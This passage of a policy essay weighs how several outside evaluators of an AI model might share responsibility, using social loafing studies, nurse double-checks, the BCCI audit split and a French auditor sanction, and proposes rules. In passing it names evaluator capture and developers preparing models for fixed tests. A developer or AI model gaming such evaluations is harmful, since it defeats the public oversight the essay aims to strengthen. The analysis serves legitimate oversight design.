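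In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students at Ohio State University clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Pairs made 71 percent of the noise expected from their members' solo efforts, groups of four made 51 percent and groups of six made 40 percent. Some of this loss occurred because sound waves partly cancel out and people don't shout in perfect time, not because people made less effort.

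The second experiment separated the two causes. Another 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or one another. On some trials, a student believed others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone.

| Noise per person, compared with shouting alone | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Really shouting together | 66% | 36% |
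| Shouting alone but believing others were shouting too | 82% | 74% |

Only reduced effort can explain the figures in the bottom row. Latané and colleagues call this social loafing and attribute about half of the loss in real groups to it. One of their explanations is that nobody could get credit or blame for their own share of the group's noise. They suggest making each person's effort identifiable, but they did not test this remedy in these experiments. The students may also have saved their strength for the solo trials, when the experimenters could tell who was shouting.

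Latané and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged poems and editorials, which is closer to an evaluator's work than shouting is. People who were one of several unidentifiable judges felt that they had made less mental effort than those who were solely responsible.

Loafing would have to be severe to make a second evaluator useless. Suppose an evaluator working alone finds 70 percent of serious flaws, and having a partner reduces that rate to 82 percent of its usual level, as in the pairs of students. Each then finds about 57 percent. If their misses are independent, the two together find about 82 percent, more than one evaluator finds alone. They would do worse than a single evaluator only if each found fewer than 45 percent.

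### Two nurses checking one medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Outside evaluation is more like this check than like shouting, because both are meant to catch errors.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. With two nurses, the error rate was 29 percent lower, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines. The study's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Whether the difference is worth a second nurse's time depends on how much harm an error does, and the same is true of a second AI evaluator.

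Other studies support a second check. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals, cites an American randomised trial in which double-checked medicines had a lower risk of any type of error. The survey found more errors among anaesthetists who did not always double-check, but it relied on self-reports. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the risk of a missed dose was 30 percent lower when staff double-checked the prescription.

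*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that one hospital saw no significant change in medication errors when it moved from two nurses checking medication to one. Staff reported four errors in seven months with single checks and five in the same months a year earlier. Nine errors are too few to show whether the second nurse had been useful, and incident reports leave out errors nobody noticed.

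The study of missed doses also cites a systematic review, which found too little evidence to say whether two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Most of the comparisons in that review had not established whether the second nurse checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that some second checks are "primed", meaning that the first nurse has already indicated the answer. For example, a nurse may hold up a syringe and ask a colleague to confirm that it contains five milligrams. In an independent check, the colleague works out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer. The patient's record may show two signatures in both cases.

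Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low can keep nurses from double-checking properly. Evaluators with three days to test a model face similar pressures. The hospital evidence modestly supports second checks and does not show that sharing responsibility usually cancels their benefit. It also suggests that a rule requiring two signatures will often produce primed checks unless it specifies how the second person must work.

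### BCCI and the space between auditors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991 after a large fraud, with estimated debts of $17 billion. Price Waterhouse and Ernst & Whinney had both audited it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, no single outside firm regularly audited BCCI until the bank gave the 1987 audit to Price Waterhouse's British firm.

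Dividing a bank's audit between two auditors, each examining a different part of the bank, can hide a fraud even if both are honest. Suppose one part of the bank lends a customer $50 million, and another part secretly supplies the money for the repayments. The first part's auditor sees a borrower who pays on time, and the second part's auditor sees an ordinary loan. Only someone who examines both parts can discover that the bank is repaying its own loan.

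BCCI's supervisors had the same problem, since none of them supervised the whole group. In 1988 they set up a College of Supervisors to share information, but GAO notes that the college had no power to supervise the group either. BCCI's chief financial officer later testified that he could not see the loan files at the bank's offices around the world and relied on the outside auditors to review them.

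The Bank of England also relied on the auditors. The Independent reported that Lord Justice Bingham, in his official inquiry, concluded that the Bank had come to depend on Price Waterhouse "to an excessive extent", although it could not delegate its duty to supervise. He found that the Bank had not pursued the truth about BCCI with enough rigour, but he did not accuse it of impropriety or incompetence.

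The divided audit does not fully explain the collapse, because audit problems continued after BCCI moved to a single auditor. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006) reports that the British profession's disciplinary body found that Price Waterhouse, by then the sole auditor, should not have given BCCI clean audit opinions for 1987, 1988 and 1989. The accounts had not properly disclosed BCCI's relationship with ICIC, another group based in the Cayman Islands.

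Price Waterhouse maintained that BCCI had deceived it. In a second article, Accountancy Age quotes the firm's chairman, who pointed out that Bingham doubted "if other auditors, similarly placed, would have acted very differently". The chairman had an obvious interest in choosing that remark. But if Bingham was right, a second firm working from the same documents would probably have been deceived too. To detect the deception, it would have needed different evidence, such as direct confirmation from the borrowers.

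Dividing the BCCI audit did not protect either firm from the creditors. Accountancy Age's *Insolvency* reports that Price Waterhouse agreed to pay $95 million and Ernst & Young, which had absorbed Ernst & Whinney, $35 million. The whole settlement came to about 2 percent of the original $11 billion claim, and insurance covered both firms' payments. The disciplinary penalty, a £150,000 fine and £825,000 in costs, came 15 years after the collapse. The creditors could identify whom to sue, but the auditors paid late and lost little compared with the damage.

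French regulators try to close the gap between audits by treating the group accounts as a separate task. In 2024 the audit regulator H2A faulted an auditor who had relied entirely on the audits of individual companies and on the other joint auditor's work. H2A expects each auditor of the group accounts to do its own work on how the companies' figures are combined.

### One bank, six separate penalties

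H2A's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions* (2026) shows how a regulator can divide the blame between joint auditors. RSM Paris and a smaller firm, Saint-Honoré BK&A, had approved the 2018 and 2019 accounts of Banque Michel Inchauspé. The case appears to be the one Daubigney described in her speech. The auditors had two months to appeal.

The auditors' report on the 2018 accounts is dated 7 May 2019. Three days later, their teams were still trying to arrange a meeting for the cross-review. Saint-Honoré last changed its review questionnaire on 7 June, and RSM last changed its own in September 2021, three days before sending it to the investigator. The report on the 2019 accounts is dated 13 May 2020, but the auditors did not receive the final accounts until 18 May.

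European law also requires someone else in each firm to review the audit of a public interest entity before the firm issues its report. In its checklist for this internal review, RSM recorded that the reviewer had examined the cross-review, which had not yet taken place. On paper, the bank's accounts had gone through two cross-reviews and two internal reviews each year, but H2A found no proof that the auditors had completed any of them before signing.

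| | Main faults | Ban from practice | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM Paris | Backdated reports, late reviews, altered file sent to the investigator | Two years, suspended | €800,000 |
| Its signing partner | The same, with a particularly active role | Two years | €200,000 |
| Its internal reviewer | Late review, altered record | Two years, suspended | €50,000 |
| Saint-Honoré | Accepted backdating, late reviews | One year, suspended | €250,000 |
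| Its signing partner | Accepted backdating, late cross-review | One year, suspended | €100,000 |
| Its internal reviewer | Late review | Reprimand only | €30,000 |

Only RSM's signing partner received a ban that was not suspended.

The regulator could still assign blame with two auditors involved because it considered what each person and firm had done. It treated RSM's conduct as more serious mainly because RSM had knowingly given the investigator an altered file. RSM had argued that it could not be responsible for the internal review because the reviewer works separately from the audit team. H2A replied that the firm must ensure that a review takes place and the reviewer must carry it out, so both were at fault. The fines do not measure blame exactly, since by law they also depend on each party's finances.

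H2A could do this because each participant had specific duties and the computer files showed when people had worked on them. If the law had merely required the two firms to cooperate, each could have claimed it was waiting for the other.

The case is less encouraging about whether auditors police each other, because neither firm reported the other. The investigation began after a dismissed member of the bank's accounting department contacted the regulator in June 2021, and the decision came more than four and a half years later. Both firms had accepted the backdating, so neither could expose the other without exposing itself. None of the charges alleged a wrong figure in the accounts, so the case does not show whether a proper cross-review would have caught one.

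### Who answers for an AI evaluation

French joint auditors sign an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole. None of the outside evaluators described earlier signed a comparable opinion that a model was safe to release. They reported on particular risks, and the developer decided whether to release the model.

The developer should answer for a bad release. Bingham's criticism of the Bank of England applies here too, because relying on an outside expert does not transfer the duty to the expert. But a developer that names five evaluators may give the public more confidence than any of them intended, and each evaluator can truthfully say that it never examined the part that failed.

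An evaluator's duties come mostly from a contract it negotiates with the developer, and the developer can enforce them. A hospital hit by a cyberattack because an evaluator missed a dangerous ability is not a party to that contract, so it would need another legal basis for a claim.

Making evaluators fully liable to the public could drive many of them out. The $11 billion claim against BCCI's auditors was more than 150 times the $71 million that donors recently committed to METR. Evaluators facing claims of that size might leave the work to companies as large as Accenture, which have more business to lose by offending a developer. The British government similarly preferred shared audits to joint ones because it wanted to limit what smaller firms could lose. Fines for neglecting a defined duty, like those in the French case, are easier to keep in proportion to an evaluator's size and do not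 require proof that anyone suffered a loss.

Licensing would provide another penalty. A French regulator can suspend an auditor for careless work, whereas an AI evaluator mainly risks losing access to the developer's models. That disciplines evaluators poorly, because a developer can withdraw access from a harsh evaluator as easily as from a careless one. A licensing body would need standards to enforce, and OpenAI says none yet exist for embedded evaluations. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty for a regulator to enforce.

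### What a rule for several evaluators would need to specify

If a law only required developers to hire two evaluators, the second could do little more than sign, as some second auditors did in Denmark. To protect against capture, the law would also have to specify what the evaluators must do and what consequences their conclusions have.

At least two evaluators should answer the same core question about the same version of the model, such as whether it can break into well-defended systems without help. They could divide the other topics between them. Under the European rule for structured finance, both agencies already rate the same instrument.

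The main drawback of having several evaluators answer the same core question is the specialist time it takes. If four evaluators have 30 days each and all spend six on the core question, that uses 24 of their 120 days, rather than six for a single evaluator. Requiring two evaluators to answer it would use 12. A fixed question would also let the developer prepare its model for the test, so someone other than the developer should choose the question and change it from time to time.

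Each evaluator should submit a dated opinion to an outside body before seeing anyone else's. This would keep the evaluators from influencing each other's first opinions, show what each one contributed, and leave a record that nobody could quietly rewrite. European law already requires the two rating agencies to work independently of each other, and French joint auditors first assess risks separately.

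One objection to barring two evaluators from talking to each other is that both may waste days on a misunderstanding a short conversation would have cleared up. They could ask the developer factual questions through a shared list without revealing their conclusions. After submitting their opinions, they could compare evidence and revise their views, keeping both versions on record. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports show that an evaluator can publish both an original and a revised assessment.

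The developer should have to name every evaluator it engaged, including any whose work it ended early, and let each publish its conclusion. Otherwise it can keep hiring evaluators until one gives a favourable report, and publish only that one. French joint audit reports include both opinions when the auditors disagree, but the European rule on credit ratings does not require the issuer to publish the second rating.

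Developers can fairly object to publishing all the evidence, which may include trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Publishing only the evaluator's conclusion and level of confidence would reveal much less. A harder problem is that a developer could sound out evaluators informally and hire only those that seem sympathetic, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. The duty to disclose should therefore begin when an evaluator first gets access to the model or to confidential results, even if nobody has signed a contract.

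One named organisation should be responsible for gaps between evaluators. It should keep a list of the serious risks and record who is examining each. Before Astra's release, such a list would have shown that no outside evaluator was named for automated AI research. BCCI's supervisors shared information for years, but no one was in charge of the whole bank, so the organisation would also need the power to order the missing work. In a shared audit, the firm that audits the group accounts has part of this role.

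Evaluators may relax because they expect this organisation to catch whatever they miss. The organisation could also become a single target for capture. A government body such as AISI would not depend on developers' fees, but without a legal right of access it would depend on their goodwill.

If evaluators reach different verdicts on an AI model, a rule would have to specify whether the release can go ahead, because publishing the disagreement does not decide this.

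The illustrative figures used earlier suggest that a split verdict is a serious warning. If each evaluator has an independent 0.2 chance of being captured, they disagree about a flawed model with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If each wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound models, they disagree about a sound one with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. For a model that was equally likely to be flawed or sound, a split verdict raises the probability of a flaw to

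0.32 / (0.32 + 0.095) = 77%.

This supports delaying the release while someone investigates the disagreement, although it would also delay nearly one in ten sound models. A time limit would reduce the burden on developers. But if the release could go ahead automatically after 30 days, a developer could just wait. If the developer could pick a third evaluator to settle the matter, it could choose a sympathetic one. Requiring a regulator's approval would avoid both problems, but the regulator would share responsibility for the release and would need enough expertise to judge the dispute.
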